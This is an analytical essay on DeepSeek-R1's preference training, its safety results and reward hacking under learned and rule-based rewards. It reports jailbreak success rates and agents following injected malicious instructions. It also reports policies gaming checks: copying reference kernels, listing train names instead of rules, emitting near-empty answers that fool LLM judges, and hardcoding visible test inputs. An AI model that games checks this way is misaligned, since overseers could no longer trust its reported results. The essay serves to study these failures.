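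DeepSeek-V3's results suggest the same thing. Dev3 was trained on part of V3's fine-tuning data, but V3 also had reinforcement learning with a reward model. V3 scored 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 85.5 on Arena-Hard, well ahead of Dev3 on both. This comparison is less controlled, because V3 doesn't produce long reasoning before it answers and the two models' training differed in other ways.

The 5.2-point gain on IF-Eval is harder to attribute, because Guo and colleagues link R1's performance on it to instruction-following data in the last stages of both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. R1 still scored below V3's 86.1.

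Even if the preference models caused the gains, it isn't clear that R1 became that much more helpful to people. The helpfulness model learned from V3's judgments, which were made in the Arena-Hard prompt format. DeepSeek then tested R1 on Arena-Hard, with OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. If the training worked, the score should have gone up even if users wouldn't prefer the new answers.

Changing the judge makes the test more independent, but perhaps not by much. V3 and GPT-4-Turbo may rate answers similarly, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

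AlpacaEval helps separate these effects because it uses the same judge as Arena-Hard but a different evaluation protocol. In the second stage, R1 closed 67% of the gap between Dev3's score and a perfect score on AlpacaEval, and 68% on Arena-Hard, so there is no sign that the shared prompt format raised the Arena-Hard score more. Preferences shared by V3 and GPT-4-Turbo could still have raised both scores. DeepSeek limited one likely bias, toward longer answers, by showing the judge only R1's final summary, and AlpacaEval's win rate also corrects for length.

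Human votes are better evidence that people liked the result. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place with OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini-Exp-1206 in the ranking with style control, which adjusts statistically for the length, formatting and tone of answers. So human voters, and not only AI judges, liked R1's answers for more than their formatting.

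But that ranking came only days after R1's release, while votes were still arriving. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the preference models, because Dev3 was never on the site and users ask about mathematics and code too, where R1's strength came mainly from rule-based training.

Some results got worse during the second stage. R1's score on C-SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in Chinese, fell from 66.9 to 63.7, while its score on the English SimpleQA rose from 24.9 to 30.1. Safety training may have made R1 refuse more of the Chinese questions, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that.

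### How safe R1 turned out to be

DeepSeek rates R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024 version). It rates its official chat service higher. There, an external filter sends any conversation containing risky keywords to V3, which decides whether to retract the response. People who download R1 don't get this protection unless they build something similar.

Guo and colleagues tested the models on 1,120 in-house questions in Chinese and English about discrimination, crime, harm to people and ethics. A later version of GPT-4o labeled the answers, and its labels matched human assessments on more than 95% of a sample. The researchers then repeated the test with *jailbreaks*, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, which they drew from a collection of 2,232 templates.

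| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

"Moderate" reasonably describes R1's results on plain questions, but it is generous for its results with jailbreaks. Comparing R1 alone with OpenAI's models is somewhat unfair, because their results include any external filters OpenAI applies. But V3 also had no filter, and it gave less than half as many unsafe answers as R1 under jailbreaks.

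Without the filter, 28.9% of R1's answers to questions about illegal behavior were unsafe, the highest share of any model Guo and colleagues tested. The filter lowers that share to 6.6%. They also write that R1 handles these questions exceptionally well, which is true only with the filter.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later independently tested R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's models, still complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious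 instructions meant to divert them from their tasks.

NIST presents the findings in openly competitive terms, with a statement from the US commerce secretary that American AI "dominates", which is a reason to read its framing with care. But the 94% jailbreak figure for the updated R1 is easy to believe, because DeepSeek itself reported 85.9% for the original. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure change between the versions.

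None of this shows that the short preference stage made R1 unsafe, or that a longer one would have made it safer. The stage may well have made R1 safer than Dev3, but DeepSeek published no safety results for Dev3. R1's reasoning ability could also account for some of the harm, since Guo and colleagues warn that it makes dangerous plans more practical to carry out. Outside researchers can't test Dev3 and R1 on the same questions to see how the whole second stage affected safety, because DeepSeek released only R1-Zero, R1 and some smaller models trained on R1's data.

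## The run behind the limit, and why stopping early helps

DeepSeek published only one measurement of reward hacking from the R1 project, and its case for stopping preference training after 400 steps rests largely on that measurement. A graph in the supplement by Guo and colleagues shows a run that used the helpfulness model as the reward. As training continues, the reward rises and the policy gets worse at Codeforces programming problems. The graph covers 700 steps. Its reward axis runs from 3.0 to 5.0, and its axis for pass@1, the share of attempts that solve the problem, runs from 0.28 to 0.36.

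Guo and colleagues explain the graph by saying that a policy can exploit systematic biases in the reward model. Its answers then get high scores but move away from what people prefer, which can show up as worse performance on tasks that need complex reasoning.

### What the graph leaves out

DeepSeek built this reward to measure helpfulness, but the falling line in the graph shows coding performance. To demonstrate hacking, DeepSeek needed to show that an independent measure of helpfulness stopped improving while the reward kept rising. It already tested R1's checkpoints on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but the graph includes neither, so the policy's essays and advice may have improved throughout the run.

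DeepSeek doesn't name the model it trained, which may have been the 30-billion-parameter model from its preparatory experiments. It also doesn't say whether the run included reasoning problems with rule-based rewards. Without them, some decline in coding would be unsurprising, because nothing in the training rewarded the policy for staying good at it. The decline is more worrying if it happened despite those rewards.

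The graph shows a single run, with no repeat and no comparison run under a different reward, so the decline could be peculiar to that run. Sampling noise probably doesn't explain it, though. For R1's main results, DeepSeek used ten Codeforces contests and sampled 16 answers to each problem. Contests at that level usually have about six problems, so each score would be based on roughly 960 answers and have a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points. If the graph used the same test, a drop across most of the eight points on its axis would be too large to be sampling noise.

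### Hacking or forgetting

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on new tasks, because the same weights serve both. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) tested this by running reinforcement learning on general chat and mathematics, one after the other. Training on the second subject typically lowered performance on the first, and training on the first could also make the policy worse at learning the second. A policy that learned mathematics before chat was 9.6 points worse at chat than one trained only on chat, while learning chat first lowered mathematics performance by only 1.3 points. DeepSeek trained R1 on reasoning first, the order with the larger loss in this test.

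The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a decline much like the one in DeepSeek's graph. Alibaba's Qwen3 models scored lower on AIME and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after the last two training stages, which added general tasks. The researchers suspect that this broader training weakened the models on hard problems, and they don't blame reward hacking. Hacking might still have contributed in the stage that used a reward model trained on human preferences, but not in the other, which was supervised fine-tuning and had no reward to hack.

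*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on mathematics and code went up after reinforcement learning from human feedback that used GRPO with no mathematics or code prompts and no KL penalty. So training on general prompts doesn't automatically damage coding, which makes DeepSeek's suspicion of its reward model more plausible. But this stage came before Nemotron's reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, when the policy had less reasoning skill to lose.

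DeepSeek also had information that isn't in the graph. Its staff could read the policy's answers and may have recognized tricks in them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that true quality often falls eventually when a policy trains against a fixed reward model, and it would be surprising if DeepSeek's helpfulness model were an exception.

Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school math problems without giving it the answers. The reward was based on the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a run that used an answer key. When they kept training far beyond that point, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed.

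Here the reward and the accuracy both concern whether the answers are right, so forgetting some other skill can't explain the gap. The researchers also read the answers and found empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and endless repetition of the final result. DeepSeek's graph would be much more convincing with a few sample answers like these.

The graph is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, but better evidence that long training with the helpfulness model harmed an ability DeepSeek cared about. That is enough to justify caution about the number of training steps. It gives less support to DeepSeek's decision not to use neural reward models for reasoning, since the helpfulness model learned from questions that involved no reasoning. At most, it supports that decision by analogy. R1-Zero's run lasted about 15 times as long as the period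 the graph covers, so a reward model for mathematics would have had to stay reliable for much longer.

Outside researchers can't easily settle the question. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an AI governance researcher explains a critique, published in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, that faults the *Nature* paper for undisclosed data sources, obstacles to reproducing the work and limited safety tests. The reproducibility complaint applies strongly to this graph. To repeat the run, a researcher would need the helpfulness model, the starting checkpoint and the mix of prompts, but DeepSeek has released only samples of the prompts. Few companies, though, publish graphs of their own training going wrong. Lewis Tunstall, one of the paper's referees, told Scientific American that without a norm of sharing much of this process, it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks.

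### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test this by starting two sets of runs from the same checkpoint with the same general prompts. One set would use the helpfulness model as the reward, and the other would learn from people's judgments without any reward model. Every 50 steps or so, they would measure coding ability and ask fresh human raters to compare the policy's answers with those of the starting checkpoint. The raters should not know which answer is which, and their judgments should not be used in training.

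| Human ratings with the reward model | Coding with the reward model | Coding without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | Holds steady | Reward hacking, with damage that spreads to coding |
| Keep rising | Falls | Falls about as much | Forgetting |
| Keep rising | Falls | Holds steady | What the reward model correctly favors conflicts with coding |
| Fall | Falls | Falls about as much | Hacking and forgetting together |

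The third outcome can occur even when the reward model is correct. Suppose it has learned that users prefer short answers, and they do. Training might then make the policy shorten its reasoning everywhere, including on programming problems that need long reasoning. Users would like the answers better, but the policy would still lose coding ability.

The comparison runs would ideally use GRPO with human ratings as the reward, but 700 steps of 512 answers would require 358,400 ratings. An alternative is to have people approve a few thousand answers, then fine-tune the policy on those until it has moved about as far from its starting point as in the other runs. This changes the training method as well as the source of the reward, so a small difference between the two sets of runs would be hard to interpret.

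The computing cost isn't prohibitive. At R1-Zero's average rate, 700 steps take about 6,800 GPU-hours, or $13,600. Three runs of each kind would cost at most about $82,000, which is what DeepSeek spent training R1 itself. They would cost far less with a 30-billion-parameter model.

### Why stopping early helps

A preference reward model is most useful early in training, when the policy's answers still resemble those the reward model learned from. At this stage, many simple improvements, such as answering the whole question, both raise the reward and satisfy users. Serious exploits usually appear later, so a short run can capture much of the real improvement before they do.

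The overoptimization law of Gao and colleagues gives a sense of how much. If a policy stops at a fraction x of the distance at which true quality peaks, the law implies that its share of the best possible gain is

$$\frac{R(x d^*)}{R(d^*)} = x\,(1 - \ln x)$$

A policy that stops at half the peak distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, and one that stops at a quarter of it gets 60%. A policy that goes to 1.5 times the peak distance still keeps 89%, but at twice the peak distance it keeps only 61%, which is worse than stopping at half.

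If distance grows in proportion to steps, a 400-step run would keep about 60% or more of the gain for any peak between steps 200 and 1,600. So DeepSeek didn't need to know the peak precisely. (With a law fitted to small models, these percentages are only a rough guide to R1.)

Early stopping would also have helped if the real problem was forgetting, which tends to get worse with more training on the new task. DeepSeek could therefore be right to limit the training even if its explanation is wrong. The cause matters to anyone who wants to train for longer, because a better reward model would reduce hacking but wouldn't stop forgetting. The obvious remedy for forgetting is to mix in more reasoning problems.

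Stopping early leaves the reward model's flaws in place. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) places early stopping among methods that detect overoptimization and halt training instead of changing the reward. Rentschler and Roberts note that stopping when validation accuracy peaks avoids the collapse but doesn't fix the underlying weakness. This may not matter much for the released R1, which doesn't use the helpfulness reward model when it answers users. It would matter if DeepSeek trained another policy with the same reward model.

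### Other ways to limit the damage

The usual alternative is a KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it acted much like early stopping, but newer work suggests this depends on the training settings.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the preferences for the reward model and judged how often each policy's answers beat a set of reference answers. The researchers stopped every run early, based on the win rate during training.

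| Method | Policy with 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Adding a KL penalty to runs that already stopped early raised the win rate by 4 to 9 points, more than we would expect if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. Some of this gain may come from tuning, since the researchers searched for the best strength of each method and a run with no regularization has no strength to tune. The policies were also tiny compared with R1. Even so, the equivalence Gao and colleagues observed between the penalty and early stopping doesn't seem to be general.

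Gradient regularization penalizes the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the policy's weights change. The idea is that if a tiny change to an answer makes its score jump, the score is more likely to be an error in the reward model. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions, but text is discrete. They also acknowledge that a reward model could be wrong over a wide, flat region.

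Regularly replacing the reference model, as DeepSeek did, raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter policy from 62.2% to 78.1% on a Reddit summarization task. These reference resets worked better than any weaker setting of the ordinary penalty. But Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward had leveled off. R1's 400 preference steps probably included only one reset, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether the reward had leveled off by then.

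A strong KL penalty can also reduce accuracy. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a flawed checker accepts some wrong answers as well as right ones, and the penalty keeps the policy near its original mix of the two. In one test, ordinary training was already shifting that mix toward right answers, but a strong penalty stopped the shift and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. If four models make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores cuts the variance of the error to a quarter, but an error they all share remains in full. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but failed to prevent several real hacks. Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the judgments of four language models. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed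 late in training.

Shared errors would have been a particular problem for DeepSeek, because reward models trained on the same 66,000 pairs would all inherit DeepSeek-V3's preferences. Each extra copy would also have had 671 billion parameters. Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the judge the correct answer for 1% of the prompts. This largely prevented the collapse, but it wouldn't work for essays, which have no single correct answer.

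Constrained optimization treats the reward model's score as a target to reach instead of a quantity to maximize. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version in which researchers first train several policies without a KL penalty, find the reward score at which each policy's true quality peaks, and use the most cautious of these scores as the threshold. In the real run, the software adjusts the weight on the reward to bring the policy to the threshold without pushing it further.

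This method would have suited R1 because it can limit one reward without ending the whole run. DeepSeek could have held the helpfulness score at its threshold while rule-based training on mathematics and code continued. But finding the threshold takes several trial runs and a trustworthy measure of true quality, and someone with such a measure could use it to decide when to stop instead.

All these methods work with a fixed reward model. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining it once, at the halfway point, would double both the distance to the peak and the gain there. Their calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, including that every new reward model is as good as the last. Early stopping is simpler but gives up that extra gain.

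### Choosing the stopping point

The safest way to choose a stopping point is to track a measure that isn't used in training. For R1's preference stage, DeepSeek could have set aside some general prompts, saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, and had people compare each checkpoint's answers with Dev3's. With 1,000 comparisons per checkpoint, the win rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Eight checkpoints would need 8,000 comparisons, a modest number for a company of DeepSeek's size. Coding and mathematics tests at the same checkpoints would detect any loss of those skills.

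A single bad result shouldn't end the run, because it may be noise. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose in *EvalStop* to stop after two consecutive falls in a held-out score and keep the best earlier checkpoint. They tested the rule in a simulated computing service where reward hacking eventually emerged in 60% of the preference-training runs and the rest stayed healthy.

Their rule caught 99.3% of the hacking runs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping at a fixed point in training caught every hacking run but also cut short 64.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss leveled off, instead of using a held-out score, missed more than half of the hacking runs. However, the researchers designed the simulated quality curves themselves and gave the hacking runs a clear rise and fall. The results show that the rule works when quality follows that pattern, but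 real scores may be much messier.

The savings also depend on how often the developer tests. In the simulation, testing after every 5% of a run saved 24% of the planned computing, while testing after every 30% saved less than 1% because two consecutive falls took too long to appear. In a 400-step stage, testing every 120 steps would produce only three results, barely enough to detect two falls in a row.

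DeepSeek doesn't say how it chose 400 steps. It may have set this limit on helpfulness training by looking at the coding scores from the run in the graph and stopping before they fell too far. It may also have used unpublished human ratings. DeepSeek replaced the reference model every 400 steps too, so the number could have just been a convenient round figure.

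## Whether rule-based rewards escape exploitation

DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards on the premise that rules are harder for a policy to exploit than learned scores, especially in long training. Most of the evidence so far has concerned learned scores. But rules have flaws too, and since R1's release several groups have observed policies exploiting them.

### The two errors of a rule

A rule-based checker can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Huang and colleagues found that mathematics checkers mostly make the first error. GRPO then pushes the policy away from a correct solution, but the policy can't use the error to get rewarded for a wrong answer. If a checker rejects "180 minutes" because it expects "3 hours", the policy can gain only by writing "3 hours", which is also correct.

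Accepting a wrong answer is the error that training can exploit, because it rewards the policy without the problem being solved. This error does the most harm when it is consistent. Zhang (2026) notes in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that training tolerates random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss, because they average out. But a gap in a test suite causes consistent errors, since the same wrong program passes the same tests every time.

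Suppose a problem asks for a function that recognizes prime numbers, and its three tests check that 2 and 7 are prime and 10 is not. A program that calls 2 and every odd number prime passes all three. In a group of sixteen answers, let two be correct, six use the odd-number shortcut and eight crash. Adding a fourth test, that 9 is not prime, changes the advantages that GRPO assigns:

| Program | Number in the group | Advantage with three tests | Advantage with the fourth test |
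|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.00 | +2.65 |
| Odd-number shortcut | 6 | +1.00 | −0.38 |
| Crashes | 8 | −1.00 | −0.38 |

With three tests, training reinforces the shortcut and the correct program equally, and three quarters of the programs it reinforces are wrong. Adding a fourth test reverses this.

Zhang measured how such gaps affect training. MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, has about three tests per task, while an extension called MBPP+ has about a hundred. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 of the tasks, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two sets of trained models differed by only 0.2 points on held-out tasks, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had registered beforehand.

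This result favors rule-based rewards. The original tests did reward some wrong code. Extra tests contradicted 2,821 passes, and an audit confirmed about 48% of those as real bugs. But training didn't teach the model to make more of these mistakes. The model had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, and the share of contradicted passes didn't grow during training, even in a run twice as long. Zhang limits the claims to small models, short tasks and short runs, and R1-Zero trained for far longer.

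### When training finds the gap

Other policies did learn to exploit a rule. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task supplied a working reference program in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and asked for a faster replacement in CUDA, a lower-level language. An incorrect kernel earned nothing. A correct one earned

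$$0.3 + \frac{\text{running time of the reference}}{\text{running time of the kernel}}$$

A policy that copies the reference earns 1.3, because its program is correct and runs at the reference's speed. A genuine kernel that works but takes twice as long earns 0.8. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's data, the policy frequently copied the reference. It also wrapped broken kernels in code that fell back on PyTorch when they failed, or defined a new program that inherited everything from the reference.

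Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task. When a policy can't write a working kernel, the copied programs may be the only ones in the group that earn any reward, and GRPO's normalization then reinforces them heavily. These exploits appeared in training runs of only 40 to 50 steps.

The researchers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model and gave zero reward to programs containing the telltale code. This model still found a partial exploit. On tasks that combined several operations, it rewrote those that needed little computation and left the one that needed a lot, such as a convolution, to PyTorch. Stricter checks prevented this too. With sixteen series of attempts per task, the final model, Kevin, produced a correct kernel for 82% of test tasks, compared with 56% before training.

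*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tests DeepSeek's claim about training length more directly. In its puzzles, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and must propose a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the results with the labels. A model can therefore pass without finding a general rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on. Such a list can't be used to classify new trains.

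To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answer again. A list of the old names then fails, while a real rule about red cars still works. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Olmo 3 family, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming check. With the ordinary checker as the reward, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250, then diverged sharply. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

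The ordinary checker is a fixed program with no neural network, yet its reward diverged from real performance partway through training, much as the fine-tuned verifier's did in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Published models show a weaker version of the same pattern. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters used no lists on 1,000 puzzles, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used 13. Rule-based rewards, like model-assigned ones, can therefore become easier to exploit as training continues.

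### Which errors spread

These results seem to conflict with Zhang's, where the policy never learned to exploit the tests. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests a reason. It trains a tiny network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that accepts one particular wrong answer to each. The experiment varies how many problems share the same wrong answer while keeping the number of accepted errors constant.

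Before training, about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong. When the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share rose to 16% on average, with individual runs ending between 2% and 56%. At a higher learning rate, having the same wrong answer accepted for every problem increased the share much more, and did so in every run.

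This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. During training, the weights move toward a wrong answer on problems where it is accepted and away from it on problems where it is rejected. Training therefore suppresses an error that is accepted on only one problem, but not one that is accepted on all of them. The effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the network.

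This fits the larger experiments fairly well. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from task to task, so a trick that passes one exercise usually fails the next, whereas copying the reference works on every kernel task and listing the trains works on every puzzle. The paper offers this only as a hypothesis about other studies, and its network has about 100,000 parameters, so the hypothesis needs testing on real language models.

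If this holds, the number of errors in a rule is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. The same paper compares two repairs to a checker that remove the same number of accepted errors. One removes the error that all the problems share, and the other removes the scattered ones. Accuracy was 8 points higher after the first repair than after the second at the normal learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one.

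### Judges that have the answer

Guo and colleagues described a second kind of reward as robust, in which a language model compares a response with a known answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious weakness in this method after one of their training runs collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing fewer than 30 tokens, often just "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the correct answer but kept marking these responses as right.

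They then tested other judges with ten near-empty responses, including a colon and a blank space, on questions from five benchmarks.

| Judge | Near-empty answers accepted, on average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
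| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained judge) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Within the Qwen family, the 72-billion-parameter judge did far worse than the 7-billion one. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite, and their attacks rarely fooled the larger judge. The two studies used different attacks and prompts, and the prompt clearly matters. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues removed the question and left only the response and the reference answer, the 72-billion-parameter judge's error rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. One plausible explanation is that a capable judge that sees the question solves it, then compares its own solution with the reference answer instead of the response.

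DeepSeek's prompt for V3 included the question and required an analysis before the verdict, but that analysis isn't a dependable defense. Asking Qwen2.5-72B to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered its average error rate to 50.9%, but the same change raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's error rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

The study didn't test V3 as a judge, and nobody has shown that these tricks work on it. R1's reinforcement learning also never used V3's verdicts on reasoning as a reward. But the results suggest that having the answer doesn't make judges robust in general. Robustness depends on the particular judge and prompt, so a developer has to test for it.

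Retraining the judge helped a great deal. The researchers took 20,000 responses, cut each one off after its first sentence, labeled the fragments incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The new judge rejected nearly all of the ten test responses, none of which were in the added data, and still agreed closely with human graders on real answers.

### What rules still have in their favor

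A defender of DeepSeek could reply that a person can read a faulty rule and fix it. Each of Kevin's early exploits left recognizable code, such as a call to PyTorch's neural-network library, and a one-line check was enough to deny it any reward. Retraining a judge is a less certain fix, because its behavior on the next strange input still has to be tested. Developers can also look for faults in a verifier before any policy trains on it. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) does this with fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program many unusual inputs.

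Kevin's environment blocked the fallback trick by giving zero reward to any program containing "try" or "except", but this rule also rejects legitimate programs that use those words for ordinary error handling. A developer also has to find a fault before repairing it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves, for the setting it studies, that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted. The record contains the verifier's verdicts, so it can't show where those verdicts were mistaken. The paper's proposed correction requires someone to audit a sample of responses independently.

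The defender's second argument is that a rule's errors don't multiply as the policy changes. A frozen reward model is also a fixed function, and in both cases only the policy's answers change. But unfamiliar writing can cause a reward model to give the wrong score, while a program that compares a boxed number with an answer key ignores everything outside the box, so it still accepts only the number in the key however the rest of the answer changes.

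That argument is very strong for numerical answers but much weaker for other rules. Even a fixed set of loopholes can do more damage as a policy learns to use them. The train checker's flaw was there from the start, but the policy took about 250 steps to begin using it heavily.

Numerical matching also leaves little to exploit. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right. The policy can reach the right number through bad reasoning, but it can't easily do so on thousands of different problems without learning some mathematics. DeepSeek's comparison is most convincing here. R1-Zero improved on AIME even though the contest was not part of its training reward, which suggests that the accuracy reward measured real ability.

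### Why open tasks are harder

A few hidden tests can cover almost all of a short function's behavior, but no practical number can do the same for a database or an operating system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the coding agent could see and run tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features without adding requirements. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, and a hidden one might join them, group the result and filter it.

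Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. At the 90th percentile of runs, the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in task size, measured in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. One agent, asked for a compiler, wrote 2,900 lines that stored the visible test inputs in a lookup table.

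The study counts the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. Ordinary bugs can make features that work separately fail together, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures were such bugs. Code size also explains only about a fifth of the variation. In addition, the agents were searching for programs that passed the tests, without any updates to their weights. For a developer choosing a reward, however, the distinction between a bug and a trick matters less, because training with these visible tests as the reward would reinforce both.

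Existing software benchmarks have the same weakness. Zhang cites an audit of two benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, that found 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Faster tests would have let DeepSeek do more reinforcement learning on software engineering, but R1 would have trained on a reward that checks correctness much less completely than an AIME answer key does.

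As tasks become more open-ended, developers have begun using neural networks to cover part of what rule-based rewards miss, although the networks have their own weaknesses. According to *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), earlier projects responded to policies that gamed instruction checkers by adding a preference reward model, or a language model that judged whether the response did what the user wanted. In mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based verifier becomes highly important for training when answers are harder to verify.

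*DeepSeek-R1* ends by predicting that reinforcement learning could solve "any task that can be effectively evaluated by a verifier". A fixed program is not necessarily an effective verifier. The neural verifier xVerify stayed accurate throughout training when it only had to compare an answer with the key, while Kevin's original rules rewarded a policy for copying. Whether a rule works also depends on the task, since answer matching is safe for calculations but useless for proofs.

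How easily a policy can exploit a reward depends mainly on how much of the task the reward captures. DeepSeek's preference for rules suited R1's mathematics problems because an answer key captured nearly everything DeepSeek wanted to reward. For a large program, a developer can infer much less about how well a reward captures the task from the fact that it is rule-based, and the safer choice may be a better set of tests, a neural judge, or both.

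## Whether better reward models lift the limit

R1's two preference reward models were scalar reward models, which score a response with only a number. DeepSeek doesn't mention updating them during the 400 steps it used them. A critic can therefore argue that R1's limit applies to frozen scalar models and not to learned rewards in general. On this view, a judge could stay reliable through much longer training if it reasoned before scoring, worked from explicit criteria and kept learning alongside the policy.

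Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, argue that a judge that writes out its assessment can use more computation on each response and so score it more accurately. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions and write long answers, argues that rubrics, or lists of specific criteria for each question, leave less room for the judge's biases. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, expect a judge to improve by learning from the hard cases that an improving policy produces.

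DeepSeek worked on both the reasoning judge and the updated judge, so its papers after R1 are a good place to start testing the objection.

### A judge that explains its scores

DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters built by Liu and colleagues, appeared in April 2025, three months after R1. Given a question and one or more responses, normally without a reference answer, it first writes principles for judging that question. It then critiques each response and finally gives each one a score from 1 to 10.

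Liu and colleagues trained the judge with GRPO on 237,000 examples with known labels. When there were several responses, the judge received a reward of +1 if it gave its highest score to the one labeled best, and −1 otherwise. Training lasted 900 steps with a KL penalty weight of 0.08, 80 times the weight in R1's first reinforcement learning stage. When the penalty was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks and became biased toward other subjects.

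The judge samples its text, so a second run on the same responses gives different principles and scores. Adding up the scores from 32 runs raised the judge's average on four benchmarks from 67.9% to 71.0%. A separate model that discarded the less reliable half of the critiques raised it to 72.8%. A scalar reward model of the same size, trained on compatible data, averaged 68.6%.

But on the benchmark with verifiable answers, the scalar model scored 66.7% and DeepSeek-GRM only 63.2%, even with all 32 runs and the filter. So the new design did worse on the kind of task for which DeepSeek had avoided learned rewards when training R1. As a judge on a sample of 300 comparisons, R1 itself did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had only fine-tuned for judging.

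These results don't show how long the judge would stay reliable during training, because Liu and colleagues never trained a policy against it. They left that to future work and warned that generative judges are too slow for large-scale reinforcement learning. Like an ensemble, repeated scoring also doesn't remove any bias that all 32 runs share.

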